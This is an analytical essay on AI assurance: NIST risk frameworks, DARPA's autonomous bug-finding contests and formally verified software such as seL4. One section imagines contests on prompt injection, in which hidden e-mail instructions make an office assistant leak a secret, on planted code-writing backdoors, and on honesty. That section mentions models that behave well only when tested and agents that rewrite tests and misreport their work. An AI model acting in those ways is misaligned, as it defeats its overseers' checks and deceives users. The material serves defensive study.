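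The Measure function is harder to apply. The manager wants to know how often the system will recommend a bad dose during a flood unlike any in its training data. The framework calls for evaluating such risks, but there is no accepted test for it to cite. NIST acknowledges a lack of consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk, and warns that people can game or oversimplify existing measures. It adds that laboratory results may differ from real-world results, and that even deciding what to test is hard.

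The other difficulty is that NIST does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. Where no law or established guideline sets a tolerance, NIST says the organisation should define a reasonable one itself. This is sensible for a utility deciding how long it could manage without its billing system, but much less so for an AI company deciding how much risk of helping someone make a pathogen is acceptable, because nearly everyone who would suffer is outside the company. NIST concedes that in some settings a framework like this may not be usable until people have worked out how to set a tolerance.

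Version 1.0 of the AI framework still appears to be current in early December 2026, but the project's web page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, announces that a revision is under way. In a March 2026 presentation to its advisers, NIST (2026) reported that the White House's AI plan of July 2025 told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These changes won't give the water utility a better way to test its chlorine system.

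NIST has meanwhile added profiles. One from July 2024 covers generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. In April 2026, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) set out a plan for another. It will cover sectors including energy, water and transportation, according to the American National Standards Institute's announcement, *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

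The AI framework is also starting to gain legal force in the same ways as its predecessor. A 2025 Texas AI law gives a company a defence if it finds and corrects a violation through its own reviews and substantially follows NIST's generative AI profile or a similar framework. Banks may face more direct pressure from a separate framework written by the bank regulator OCC (2026). It sets out risk tiers and illustrative controls for examiners who review how banks use AI.

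NIST left the evaluation of the framework's effectiveness to future work in 2023. It doesn't seem to have published anything since then that measures whether organisations using the framework have more trustworthy AI.

### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST has also extended the Cybersecurity Framework itself to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft of a community profile published in December 2025, keeps the framework's existing outcomes and adds advice on AI. Its three parts cover protecting an organisation's own AI systems ("Secure"), using AI for cybersecurity ("Defend") and stopping attackers who use AI ("Thwart"). For the water utility, these might mean preventing tampering with the chlorine system's sensor data, using AI to read the logs that nobody reads, and training staff not to trust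 a phone call in what sounds like the manager's voice.

The profile responds to requests from its intended users. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), a set of slides, reports that heads of security were already busy and wanted to know what to do first. Practitioners also asked NIST not to duplicate existing work, and complained that AI and cybersecurity specialists used different words for the same things. NIST planned to release a fuller public draft in 2026, but it does not appear to have done so by early December. It also plans another workshop and possibly a second public draft before the final version.

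A related NIST project adapts the controls in SP 800-53 to particular uses of AI through "control overlays". NIST published a draft outline for these in January 2026 and lists four subjects for them: agents, large language models, prediction and classification. When the overlays are ready, an organisation will be able to go from a general outcome, such as limiting access to a system, to controls written for an AI agent that reads e-mail and runs programs.

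Both projects address the first of the three questions about AI assurance, whether somebody can attack the system. They partly address the second, because the profile also covers attackers who use AI. They do much less to establish whether a model behaves as intended when nobody is attacking it.

### Proposals for frontier AI

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O’Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommends combining three approaches to managing risks from the most advanced AI models. A functional approach lists what a developer should achieve, as NIST's framework does. A lifecycle approach assigns safety work to each stage of building and releasing a model. A threat-based approach collects the methods attackers use, so that defenders can prepare for them. The paper recommends all three because each has blind spots. For example, lists of functions make it hard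 to tell which activities matter most, and lists of attackers' methods leave out accidents.

To try this out, they applied the functional and lifecycle approaches to the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. They found many measures that future commitments or laws could add, including pre-release reviews that depend on the results of risk assessments, and plans for monitoring models and responding to incidents after release. This is fairly good evidence that a framework can help people notice gaps, even in a list that experts have already negotiated.

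Ee and colleagues suggested starting with NIST's AI framework, but they pointed out that AI had no equivalent of the 1,000 detailed controls in SP 800-53 and recommended writing one for frontier AI. NIST's overlays partly fill this gap, but they mainly cover security, and Ee and colleagues also wanted controls for safety.

### Can a framework come before the science?

The missing catalogue points to the main objection to using this approach for AI assurance, which is that many of the outcomes that matter have no established method and are still research problems. In 2013, by contrast, NIST collected cybersecurity standards and practices that companies already used. When the water utility decided to authenticate its staff, it could look up how to do so, and an examiner could check the result.

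How serious this is depends on the question. Developers can use many ordinary controls to prevent model theft, including personal accounts and limits on access. Their defences against malicious prompts are weaker, since NIST's proof about guardrails means that no fixed set is enough. Evaluators can look for dangerous capabilities but can't rule them out. To check whether a model behaves as intended, an ordinary company has almost no test that it could run and trust as it would a test of its backups.

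This objection slightly overstates the evidence for cybersecurity controls, few of which have been through anything like a clinical trial. But engineers understand why an offline backup helps against criminals who encrypt a company's files, and they can check that it restores. Nobody has a comparable explanation of why a model that behaved well in a test will behave well on a new task.

Organisations are using AI now and can't wait for the science to be settled. Someone has to be responsible for the system, know where it runs and have a way to turn it off, and none of this requires a breakthrough. A shared vocabulary also helps, and NIST is consulting until 18 December 2026 on a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI and ways to reduce the damage (NIST, 2026). New advice can also build on an existing framework. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence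 Training* (2026), voluntary advice for developers whose AI agents act outside their instructions, refers throughout to outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework.

I find this convincing as an argument for having a framework, but not for treating a completed one as assurance.

 

A company can record in its profile that it has evaluated a model's safety even if the evaluation was weak, and a reader might not notice. NIST could reduce this danger by stating beside each outcome whether a reliable method exists, experts disagree about the methods, or nobody yet knows how to achieve it. DARPA and other research funders could use the last group as a list of problems to fund.

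A framework also needs other people to check and enforce it. In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven American systems for enforcing security requirements in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They concluded that an effective system needs a capable institution in charge, security requirements, compliance checks and means of enforcement. They rated self-regulation with voluntary government help low on security and likely compliance, though it was among the least burdensome options for companies. These ratings are the researchers' judgements about possible arrangements for AI, but they fit the history of the Cybersecurity Framework, which supplied only loose requirements and left the rest to regulators, insurers and courts.

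Those institutions could draw on controls that an outsider can check. They could already insist that frontier AI companies have ordinary protections against theft and a named person with the authority to shut a model down. For dangerous capabilities, someone outside the company should set the acceptable level of risk, because a company that chooses its own target can always meet that target by lowering it.

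## Research by competition: the Cyber Grand Challenge and the AI Cyber Challenge

NIST can collect methods into a framework only after somebody has invented them. DARPA sometimes offers a prize for a method that doesn't exist yet. In its two large cybersecurity competitions, entrants built software to find and repair security flaws without human help. The 2016 entries did this on small programs that DARPA had commissioned for the contest, and the 2025 entries did it on open-source code in everyday use.

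### Prizes, grants, contracts and benchmarks

A grant pays researchers to study a question, and they normally keep the money even if the answer is disappointing. A contract pays a chosen supplier for agreed work. In a prize competition, the sponsor describes the result it wants and pays whoever comes closest, so it doesn't have to guess which team or technique will succeed. Brumley (2018) recalls in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that a two-person team from the University of Idaho reached the 2016 final.

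A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a method for scoring the answers. Anyone can run it at any time, and there is no prize. Once the problems are public, developers can tune their systems to them, and the answers may end up in an AI model's training data. A competition can avoid this by releasing new problems at the event.

In practice sponsors mix all four. The first contest had a budget of $55 million, according to *Communications of the ACM*, and less than $4 million of that was prize money for the final. Contractors wrote the flawed programs, and El-Faramawi and Maggiore later turned them into a benchmark, *cb-multios*, by adapting them to ordinary operating systems.

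### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Mike Walker, a DARPA programme manager, launched the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2013, and more than 100 teams entered. In the qualifying round, their systems had 24 hours to work through 131 unfamiliar programs with planted flaws. Seven teams reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. It lasted 96 rounds and a little over nine hours, according to the times in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. The machines had no connection to the outside world during the final.

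The programs ran on DECREE, a stripped-down version of Linux that DARPA built for the contest. A DECREE program could make only seven kinds of request to the operating system, and it could not open files or run multiple threads. The same input always produced the same output (LegitBS, *What is DECREE?*, 2016), so a referee could reproduce any attack.

Each program imitated a network service, and the systems received it as machine code, without the human-readable source code. The systems had to find a flaw, prove it existed and write a replacement program without it. In the final, they could prove a flaw in two ways. They could crash the service with previously agreed values in the processor's registers, which represented taking control of a computer, or extract four bytes from a secret page of memory, which represented stealing data.

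Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, describe how they designed the scoring. For each service in each round, a team's score was

100 × availability × security × evaluation.

*Availability* ran from 0 to 1. Each service's author had supplied a generator that could produce thousands of test cases, and a replacement lost points if it failed some of them or used much more time or memory than the original. *Security* was 2 if no rival broke the team's version of the service and 1 if any rival did. *Evaluation* was 1 plus the share of the six rivals whose versions the team broke. For example, a team scored 100 × 0.9 × 2 × 1.5 = 270 if its service was slightly slow and had an availability of 0.9, no rival broke that service, and the team broke three rivals' versions. The designers multiplied the terms because the easiest way to make a program perfectly secure is to make it do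 nothing, and such a program would have zero availability and therefore score zero.

DARPA (2016) published the placings and prizes after checking them for three days. The scores below come from DARPA's raw data, which the blogger fuzyll analysed.

| Place | System | Team | Score | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mayhem | ForAllSecure, Pittsburgh | 270,042 | $2 million |
| 2 | Xandra | TECHx, Ithaca and Charlottesville | 262,036 | $1 million |
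| 3 | Mechanical Phish | Shellphish, Santa Barbara | 254,452 | $750,000 |
| 4 | Rubeus | Deep Red, Arlington | 251,759 | – |
| 5 | Galactica | CodeJitsu, Berkeley, Syracuse and Lausanne | 247,534 | – |
| 6 | Jima | CSDS, Moscow (Idaho) | 246,437 | – |
| 7 | Crspy | disekt, Athens (Georgia) | 236,248 | – |

*the only winning move* (fuzyll, 2016) also calculates that a team that switched on its machine and did nothing would have scored about 258,500, enough for third place and $750,000. Mayhem, the winner, did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds because of a problem with receiving data.

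The rules explain most of this. A team that replaced a service got zero for it in that round, to represent downtime. An unnecessary patch therefore lost the team 200 points, and most patches were unnecessary because rivals broke only 20 of the 82 services. In the qualifying round, the referee had also tried the service authors' own attacks on every replacement, which gave an idle entrant a score of zero, but the final left those attacks out. The figure of 258,500 may be a little high, because some attacks that failed against patched rivals might have worked on a machine that had patched nothing.

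### Mayhem against people

The next day Mayhem played against 14 human teams in the hacking tournament at the DEF CON conference. Walker had predicted that anything better than last place would be shocking. In the final table from the organisers, LegitBS (2016), Mayhem came last with 72,047 points, just behind a team with 73,368. The winners had 113,555. Brumley says Mayhem was ahead of some of the human teams for two of the three days.

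This was a poor experiment, because faulty data may have hurt Mayhem's result and human help may have improved it. The organisers had rebuilt the contest's infrastructure, and their version swapped the sender and the receiver in the records of network traffic. People noticed and turned the records around, but Mayhem could not interpret them until one of its makers spent much of a night fixing the problem by hand, as he tells Vamosi in *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, a ForAllSecure podcast. The all-machine final had forbidden such help. Mayhem did have some successes. It wrote a complicated attack on a flaw that the winning team had thought too awkward to exploit, and that team copied some of Mayhem's patches because it trusted a machine not to have hidden a back door in them.

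### What DECREE left unproved

In DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), Walker called the final "clear proof of principle" and compared it with the Wright brothers' first flight. This seems fair, provided the comparison also conveys how limited the demonstration was. The contest gave no evidence about programs that open files, run several threads or communicate with other programs, as ordinary programs do.

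Goodman and Dinaburg (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne*, describe applying a contest system to widely used software. Their company, Trail of Bits, had built the system that found flaws for the Deep Red team. In August 2016 they used it to examine zlib, a compression library in almost every computer. They moved zlib to DECREE instead of adapting the system to Linux. This required zlib's source code, stand-ins for the missing Linux functions, and small handwritten programs to feed zlib its input. They found no memory errors, which didn't surprise them because many people had examined zlib before. The examination ran automatically, but somebody who understood zlib had to set it up.

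The contest also covered only flaws that crash a program or expose its memory. Neither the master password nor the timing leak in the login program described earlier would have counted. Brumley says a machine will miss timing attacks until a person has told it to look for them.

The prize helped to create a product, Mayhem. The Pentagon later gave its maker, ForAllSecure, a $45 million contract to look for flaws in military software, according to SoS-VO's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs for the Pentagon*. Cloudflare also uses Mayhem.

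### The AI Cyber Challenge

In 2023 DARPA announced a second contest, together with ARPA-H, the government's agency for high-risk health research. Language models could now read and write code, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave the teams credits to use their models. This time the entries worked with the source code of real open-source projects, such as curl, which transfers data over the internet. Organisers planted flaws in copies of that code. They based most of these on past flaws but wrote new versions, so that a model couldn't rely on answers from its training data.

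At the semifinal in August 2024, systems from 42 teams found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, according to DARPA (2024). They also found a real flaw in SQLite3, a widely used database program. The seven best teams had another year to prepare for the final, where their systems ran for about 143 hours with no human help. They found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), up from 37 and 25 per cent at the semifinal, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws in the final and later corrected the number, so older reports give lower percentages.

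The systems improved, but the conditions also became easier. The semifinal environment was tightly restricted, and a team could submit a patch only for a flaw its own system had found. In the final, each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models, and could submit patches for flaws it hadn't managed to trigger. For *SoK* (2026), a study by competitors and organisers, Zhang, Park and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the final's problems. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. In laboratory conditions it found 34 of the 63 flaws. The contest systems found 22 that it missed, including some that only a properly formed PDF or spreadsheet could reach, and Zhang and colleagues give language models most of the credit.

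Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won $4 million with 392.8 points. Trail of Bits won $3 million with 219.4, and Theori, a security company, won $1.5 million with 210.7. The scoring favoured what a software maintainer would find useful, with up to six points for a patch and up to two for proof of a flaw. Slow or inaccurate work earned fewer points. Team Atlanta owed much of its lead to reliability, because the second- and third-place systems failed well before the end. Zhang and colleagues think a system applying only basic techniques could have finished in the top three if it had kept running.

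#### Real flaws and real costs

DARPA announced that the systems had also found 18 real flaws and written 11 patches for real flaws. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, with 12 patched. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that outside engineers went through the candidates and reproduced 27. Some of these were not security problems. The developers of Apache POI, for example, warn users to expect any type of exception when the software processes a document, so they don't treat such exceptions as flaws.

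DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared this with the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. The comparison is too favorable to the machines, because DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts correct verdicts on other people's bug reports as tasks, as well as patches. The slides list total spending of $359,000, including $82,000 for language models. Dividing the total by the 72 planted and real flaws in DARPA's count gives about $5,000 per flaw, patches included. That is still cheap compared with many human audits, but it leaves out two years of development.

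The patches call for more caution than the price, because a patch can pass automatic tests and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave the final's flaws to two simpler AI programs and had people read every patch that passed the tests. They found that between 38 and 46 per cent were wrong. One patch stopped an image library from crashing but gave it the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Others put a limit on a loop instead of fixing the fault that made it run forever. The contest systems also produced wrong patches that passed the tests, mostly at lower rates. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that the team behind OSS-CRS, a project that grew out of the contest, later reviewed 630 AI-written patches and found 20 to 40 per cent wrong.

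#### From contest to use

Finalists had to publish their systems as open source to collect their prizes, and four of the seven did so on the day of the results. Many of the systems were still hard to use because they depended on the contest's infrastructure. OSS-CRS gives such systems a common way to run on other computers. In April 2026 it moved to the Open Source Security Foundation, a neutral body that can maintain it.

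DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for teams that used their systems on important real software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. According to Woeste, one finalist's system, FuzzingBrain, has found 62 flaws in 26 projects since the contest, and maintainers have confirmed 43 and fixed 36; Team Atlanta has reported 25, of which maintainers have fixed nine and confirmed eight more.

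These are good results for a research programme less than a year after its final. Operators of critical infrastructure, whom DARPA most wanted to help, have been slower to adopt the tools. A Theori researcher told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had agreements with "fewer than five" of them, and that some couldn't get internal permission to use AI tools. Volunteer maintainers, by contrast, receive too many reports. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, write from experience at Google that finding more flaws adds to maintainers' work unless somebody also helps fix them.

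### What such a contest needs

A useful contest needs automatic scoring. Price and colleagues ruled out expert judgement because the machines would submit too many answers for people to read. A crash is an excellent automatic test because a program either crashes or doesn't, and the scoring system can repeat the attack. Patches are harder to judge because somebody has to decide what the program should have done. Tests written in advance catch only some mistakes, which is why they missed the wrong colours.

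Entrants must also find it easier to solve the problem than to fake a solution. The designers of the first contest worried a great deal about this but still missed things. They had padded the small DECREE programs with useless data and calculations so that a genuine patch wouldn't seem slow by comparison. Teams cut out the padding and used the time and memory they saved for general-purpose defences, whereas the designers had wanted them to repair the particular flaw. Price and colleagues recommend testing the scoring rules in advance with imaginary entrants who only attack, only defend or do nothing.

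Finally, a competition needs people outside it who will use its results. Nobody outside the contest ran DECREE, so even a perfect patch for it was of no use to anyone. The AI Cyber Challenge used real software with active maintainers, but DARPA had to pay for more work after the final before many of them benefited.

### Three imagined contests for AI

#### Resisting attack

Suppose each team receives the same AI model, set up as an office assistant that reads e-mail, and builds defences around it. The referee gives every assistant a secret code number and changes it each round. Rival teams send e-mails with hidden instructions, and an attack succeeds if the number appears in anything the assistant sends out. The number serves the same purpose as DECREE's secret page. The old formula also works if availability is the share of ordinary office jobs that the assistant completes, so an assistant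 that refuses to read any e-mail scores zero.

This contest comes closest of the three to meeting all the conditions. Plenty of companies want safer assistants, and the referee only has to search for a number. But a team could cheat by adding a filter that blocks the number and leaving the assistant as easy to trick as before. A few teams did something similar in 2016, using filters that cut off any session that seemed to refer to the secret page. The sponsor could forbid several other actions, such as paying a false invoice in a simulated bank, and choose among them at random in each round. It should also send its own attacks, so that an undefended assistant doesn't look secure merely because the rival teams are weak.

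Two problems remain. If the forbidden action were helping a poisoner, an expert would have to judge whether the answer was any help, and the sponsor could afford that only for a sample. The result would also become outdated quickly, given NIST's proof about guardrails, so the sponsor could repeat the contest every few months, with prizes for new attacks as well as defences.

#### Finding a planted backdoor

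In this contest, the sponsor trains 100 models and plants a backdoor in 50 of them. A backdoored model writes sound code unless its instructions contain a certain phrase, which makes it add a security hole. Entrants get the weights of all 100 models and have to identify the backdoored ones.

A coin toss would be right about half the time, so the sponsor should also ask for the phrase. The referee can then type it in and check for the hole, much as it would check a proof of vulnerability. If the phrase is three words from a list of 10,000, there are 10,000³, or a trillion, possibilities, which is far too many to guess. CAISI is a possible user, since its duties include looking for backdoors in the AI systems of foreign adversaries.

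The weak point is that the backdoors are planted. Planting one takes extra training, and entrants might learn to recognise signs of that training without learning anything about backdoors. The AI Cyber Challenge had a mild version of this problem, because a few planted flaws carried a "flag" label and a program could repair them by deleting the labelled code. The sponsor could give the 50 clean models the same amount of harmless extra training. It could also hire several groups to plant the backdoors by different methods, and keep one group's work back for the final. Asking entrants for the phrase also helps here, because signs of extra training don't reveal it.

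A foreign intelligence service may still hide its backdoors better than a contractor does. The AI Cyber Challenge included eight challenges with no planted flaw, solely so that the systems could look for real ones. A backdoor contest could likewise include some models already in public use. Finding a phrase that set off a real backdoor in one of them would be a remarkable discovery, but if nobody found such a phrase, the models might be clean or the methods might be too weak.

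#### Showing that a model is honest

Suppose the prize went to the team that could show its model is honest, meaning that the model doesn't assert what it believes is false. Many users would be interested, but the referee could check only whether an answer is true, not whether the model believed it. A false answer may be an innocent mistake, and a true answer may come from a model that would lie if it had something to gain.

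A team could also very easily fake a good result by training its model to behave perfectly on anything that looks like a test, or to answer "I'm not sure" to every awkward question. Extra test questions don't solve this, because a dishonest model that recognises a test would give the same answers as an honest one.

The sponsor could replace the broad claim with one that a referee can check. For example, a programming agent reports what it has done at the end of a job. A referee with a complete log of the agent's actions can check whether it ran the tests listed in its report, or rewrote one of them to make it pass. Entrants would compete to build agents whose reports match the log, with points for finishing the job so that an agent can't win by doing nothing. The contest would be worthwhile and would have customers in every software company. Success in it would be evidence about reports on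 programming, but only weak evidence about anything else.

A competition could also reward people for catching models in a lie. The referee would give a model a fact in its instructions, and a rival would win by getting the model to deny knowing it. A team would keep its points until someone caught its model, just as teams in 2016 kept theirs until someone broke their service. The weakness would also be the same. In 2016, 62 of the 82 services survived because no rival broke them, whether or not anyone had repaired them. Until researchers have a better way to tell what a model takes to be true, a prize for general honesty would mostly reward the teams that faced the weakest questioners. Grants and contracts, through programmes such as DARPA's AI Forge, would be a better way to fund the search for such a method.

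## Research by proof: formally verified software

If nobody breaks a program in a competition, the program may be secure or the attackers may be weak. DARPA has also funded software whose developers prove, with a computer checking every step, that whole classes of attack can't work. Such a proof covers even attacks that nobody has thought of yet, as long as they belong to those classes.

### A message and a buffer

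A buffer is a stretch of memory with a fixed size. Suppose a drone keeps each radio command in a buffer with room for eight characters, and this function copies the command there:

```
i = 0
while i < length and i < 8:
    buffer[i] = message[i]
    i = i + 1
```

Computers count from 0, so the eight places are buffer[0] to buffer[7]. If the function wrote a ninth character, it would overwrite whatever came next in memory. Attackers have exploited this kind of mistake for decades, because they can sometimes use the extra characters to make the computer run their own instructions.

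The *specification* is one line: for every message of any length, the function writes only to buffer[0] through buffer[7].

The *proof* is nearly as short. Only the third line writes to the buffer, and the computer reaches it only when i is less than 8. Since i starts at 0 and only increases, every write goes to a place from 0 to 7, for every possible message. If the programmer had typed "i <= 8" by mistake, the argument would fail at i = 8 and a proof checker would reject it.

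The *assumptions* are what the proof takes for granted. Here they include that the buffer has eight places, that the compiler (the program that turns code into machine instructions) translates the function correctly, that the memory chip works, and that no other program changes i while the function is running. If any of these is false, the function may write past the end of the buffer even though the proof contains no mistake.

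A specification can also leave out something important. If the drone receives "CLIMB 1000", the function stores only "CLIMB 10", and the drone climbs 10 feet instead of 1,000. The function still meets its specification, as would a function that did nothing. A better specification would require the function to reject messages that don't fit, but whoever writes it has to foresee the problem.

### HACMS

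DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ended in 2017, tried formal verification on whole vehicles. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, describe the aim as ending the cycle of "patch and pray", in which engineers fix each flaw after someone finds it. Their aircraft project cost $18 million over four and a half years, according to Computerworld.

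Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the project's researchers developed their tools on a small quadcopter that anyone could study, and Boeing's engineers then applied the tools to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that only they could work on. This was sensible because it tested whether people other than the inventors could use the tools.

The Little Bird is 32 feet long and can fly itself. One of its computers controls the flight, and another, the mission computer, communicates with the ground and runs extras such as a camera. DARPA's red team, a group of professional hackers, broke into the original version within an hour. According to DARPA's case study *HACMS*, they easily got from there to the flight computer.

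To rebuild the software, the researchers and Boeing first wrote a precise model of which components could send data to which. They proved properties of the model, such as that the aircraft ignores commands from a ground station that lacks the necessary authority. They rewrote important components in Ivory, a programming language designed to prevent mistakes like writing a ninth character into space for eight. A small operating-system kernel called seL4 separated the components on the mission computer. Finally, a tool generated the system from the model, so that nobody could accidentally build something different by hand.

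Some of the helicopter's software was not formally verified. The camera software was ordinary code in its own compartment. The flight computer kept a commercial operating system because of its particular hardware, and the team accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. Most of the tool that generated the system was also unverified.

#### What the red team could and couldn't do

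The red team received the design documents, the models, the results of the analysis, the source code and the finished programs. DARPA gave them six weeks with the rebuilt helicopter, and they failed to break in. DARPA then gave them control of the camera's compartment, as though a supplier had delivered a camera with malicious software, and they couldn't break out of the compartment.

DARPA repeated the test in flight with two pilots on board. Cofer and colleagues describe two failed attacks from the flight tests. In one, an infected device in a USB socket tried to spread a virus and disable the camera. In the other, the camera software tried to reroute the helicopter into airspace that was off limits for the test. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) adds that the attackers compromised some subsystems but could not affect safe flight.

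In its final report, the red team said it had found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the verified components. DARPA later invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to attack the quadcopter, and none succeeded, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*.

These results are impressive, but they don't isolate the effect of the proofs. The original quadcopter used unencrypted radio messages, for example, and encryption would have stopped some attacks without any proofs. Putting the camera in a separate compartment would probably have helped even with an unverified kernel. The proofs give a reason to expect that a seventh week of attacks would have had the same result as the first six. DARPA slightly overstates this when it says that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera's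 compartment, since the guarantee depends on assumptions and on some unverified code.

The security requirements also had deliberate limits. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any command, including one that destroys the aircraft, and that an enemy can always jam the radio. An attacker who stole an operator's identity could therefore crash the helicopter without violating the specification. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that HACMS did not consider commands that look harmless but cause a failure.

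### What seL4's makers proved

A kernel is the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can undermine every other program. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that does little more than share memory among programs, schedule them and pass messages between them. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported the first proof that a complete general-purpose kernel followed its specification.

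The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, a language close to machine instructions. The proof covered 7,500 of the C lines, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. The proof was 200,000 lines long, about 27 for each line of code it covered. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, including nine spent on general tools and libraries, and Klein and colleagues thought they could verify a similar kernel in about six person-years.

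Klein and colleagues proved a property called refinement. Their abstract specification describes what the kernel does in response to every request, but not how. They proved that if the C code and the specification start in matching states, then for any step the C code takes, the specification allows a step that leads to matching states again. This holds for every later step too, so the code can never do anything that the specification forbids. The proof does not restrict what programs running on the kernel do, so it covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. Therefore, if the proof's assumptions hold, no program can crash the kernel or send it into an endless loop.

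The team later proved that the specification itself enforces security. On the processors these proofs cover, a program can't change another program's data without permission (integrity) or learn its secrets (confidentiality). For some processors, the proofs also extend to the machine code, which removes the need to trust the compiler. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains, and these are the main items:

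| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct (about 340 lines on Arm processors) | A mistake in the code for entering or leaving the kernel |
| The hardware works | A cosmic ray changes a value in memory |
| The kernel starts up correctly (about 1,200 lines) | The kernel begins in a state that the proof doesn't cover |
| Devices that access memory directly behave properly | A faulty driver makes a device overwrite the kernel |
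| For confidentiality, secrets leak only through channels in the model | A program works out a secret from how long something takes |

The last of these is the same gap as in the login program, whose proof said nothing about timing.

The seL4 project reports no functional defects in its verified code since 2009, after more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, it found small defects in every kind of unverified code, including the start-up code and places where the hardware or the compiler didn't behave as assumed. This is the developers' own count, but it is some evidence of how much the proof achieved, because the verified and unverified code belong to the same project. Defects are rarer even in the project's unverified code than in ordinary software.

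Other verified programs can fail in the same place. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes running a fuzzer on a verified version of zlib and finding a buffer overflow in the runtime, the supporting software a program needs to run. The proof had assumed the runtime was correct.

### From HACMS to proofs written by AI

DARPA has since used the HACMS tools on satellites and self-driving trucks. A later programme, PROVERS, is meant to make such proofs practical for engineers who aren't specialists, and it funds some of the continuing work on seL4. Proofcraft (2026), a company that verifies seL4, announced in June that it had proved the correctness of a version for systems such as cars, where critical and less critical tasks share a computer. The proof covers one family of processors, and PROVERS is funding its extension to another. In August, the company finished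 the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

Specialists were still working through features and processors 17 years after the first proof, which suggests how much work it takes to keep a proof up to date. The software company Tweag (2026) describes maintenance as one of the biggest costs, because a small change in a program can affect many proofs.

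AI has recently made proofs much easier to produce. The developers of F*, a language for writing programs with proofs, say that the models of late 2025 largely made AI automation a reality. In February 2026, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* reported an AI system that could prove about 52 per cent of 660 important seL4 theorems, up from 27 per cent for earlier methods. By October, two researchers at MIT had used AI agents to verify an entire kernel.

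In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small Unix-like system with 6,657 lines of code. The work took 102 days, including building their method from scratch. If both worked on it every day, that is 204 person-days, compared with about 20 person-years for the seL4 proof. The comparison is rough because the kernels and theorems differ. The xv6 proof covers the start-up and assembly code that the seL4 proof assumes correct, but it doesn't show that one program can't learn another's secrets. A proof checker checked all 1.6 million lines of the proof, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich didn't need to read them. They did have to plan the work in detail, and their instructions to the AI agents were about three times as long as their paper.

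Other projects have verified software that people already use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes using the company's model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled computer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that Claude found hundreds of errors while producing them. The specifications took little work to write because the libraries already had automatic tests for crashes. Claude turned each test into the claim that no input of the permitted size causes a crash, which a library can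 satisfy and still give wrong answers.

Verifying Signal, the encrypted messaging service, required a more ambitious specification. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used Google DeepMind's AI agents to prove properties such as forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. The proof has about 6.5 million lines. People still have to trust the specifications and descriptions of the processor it rests on, which total about 26,000 lines, and a person guided the agent that wrote the specifications. The work covers one-to-one messaging but not the rest of Signal's library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

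Formally verified software still needs testing, even when AI makes proofs easier to produce. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified, and estimates that this took 20 to 40 times less supervision than comparable work by hand. The proof tool could not detect some defects, which Philipp resolved by testing against known answers, connecting the software to other programs, or having a person review it.

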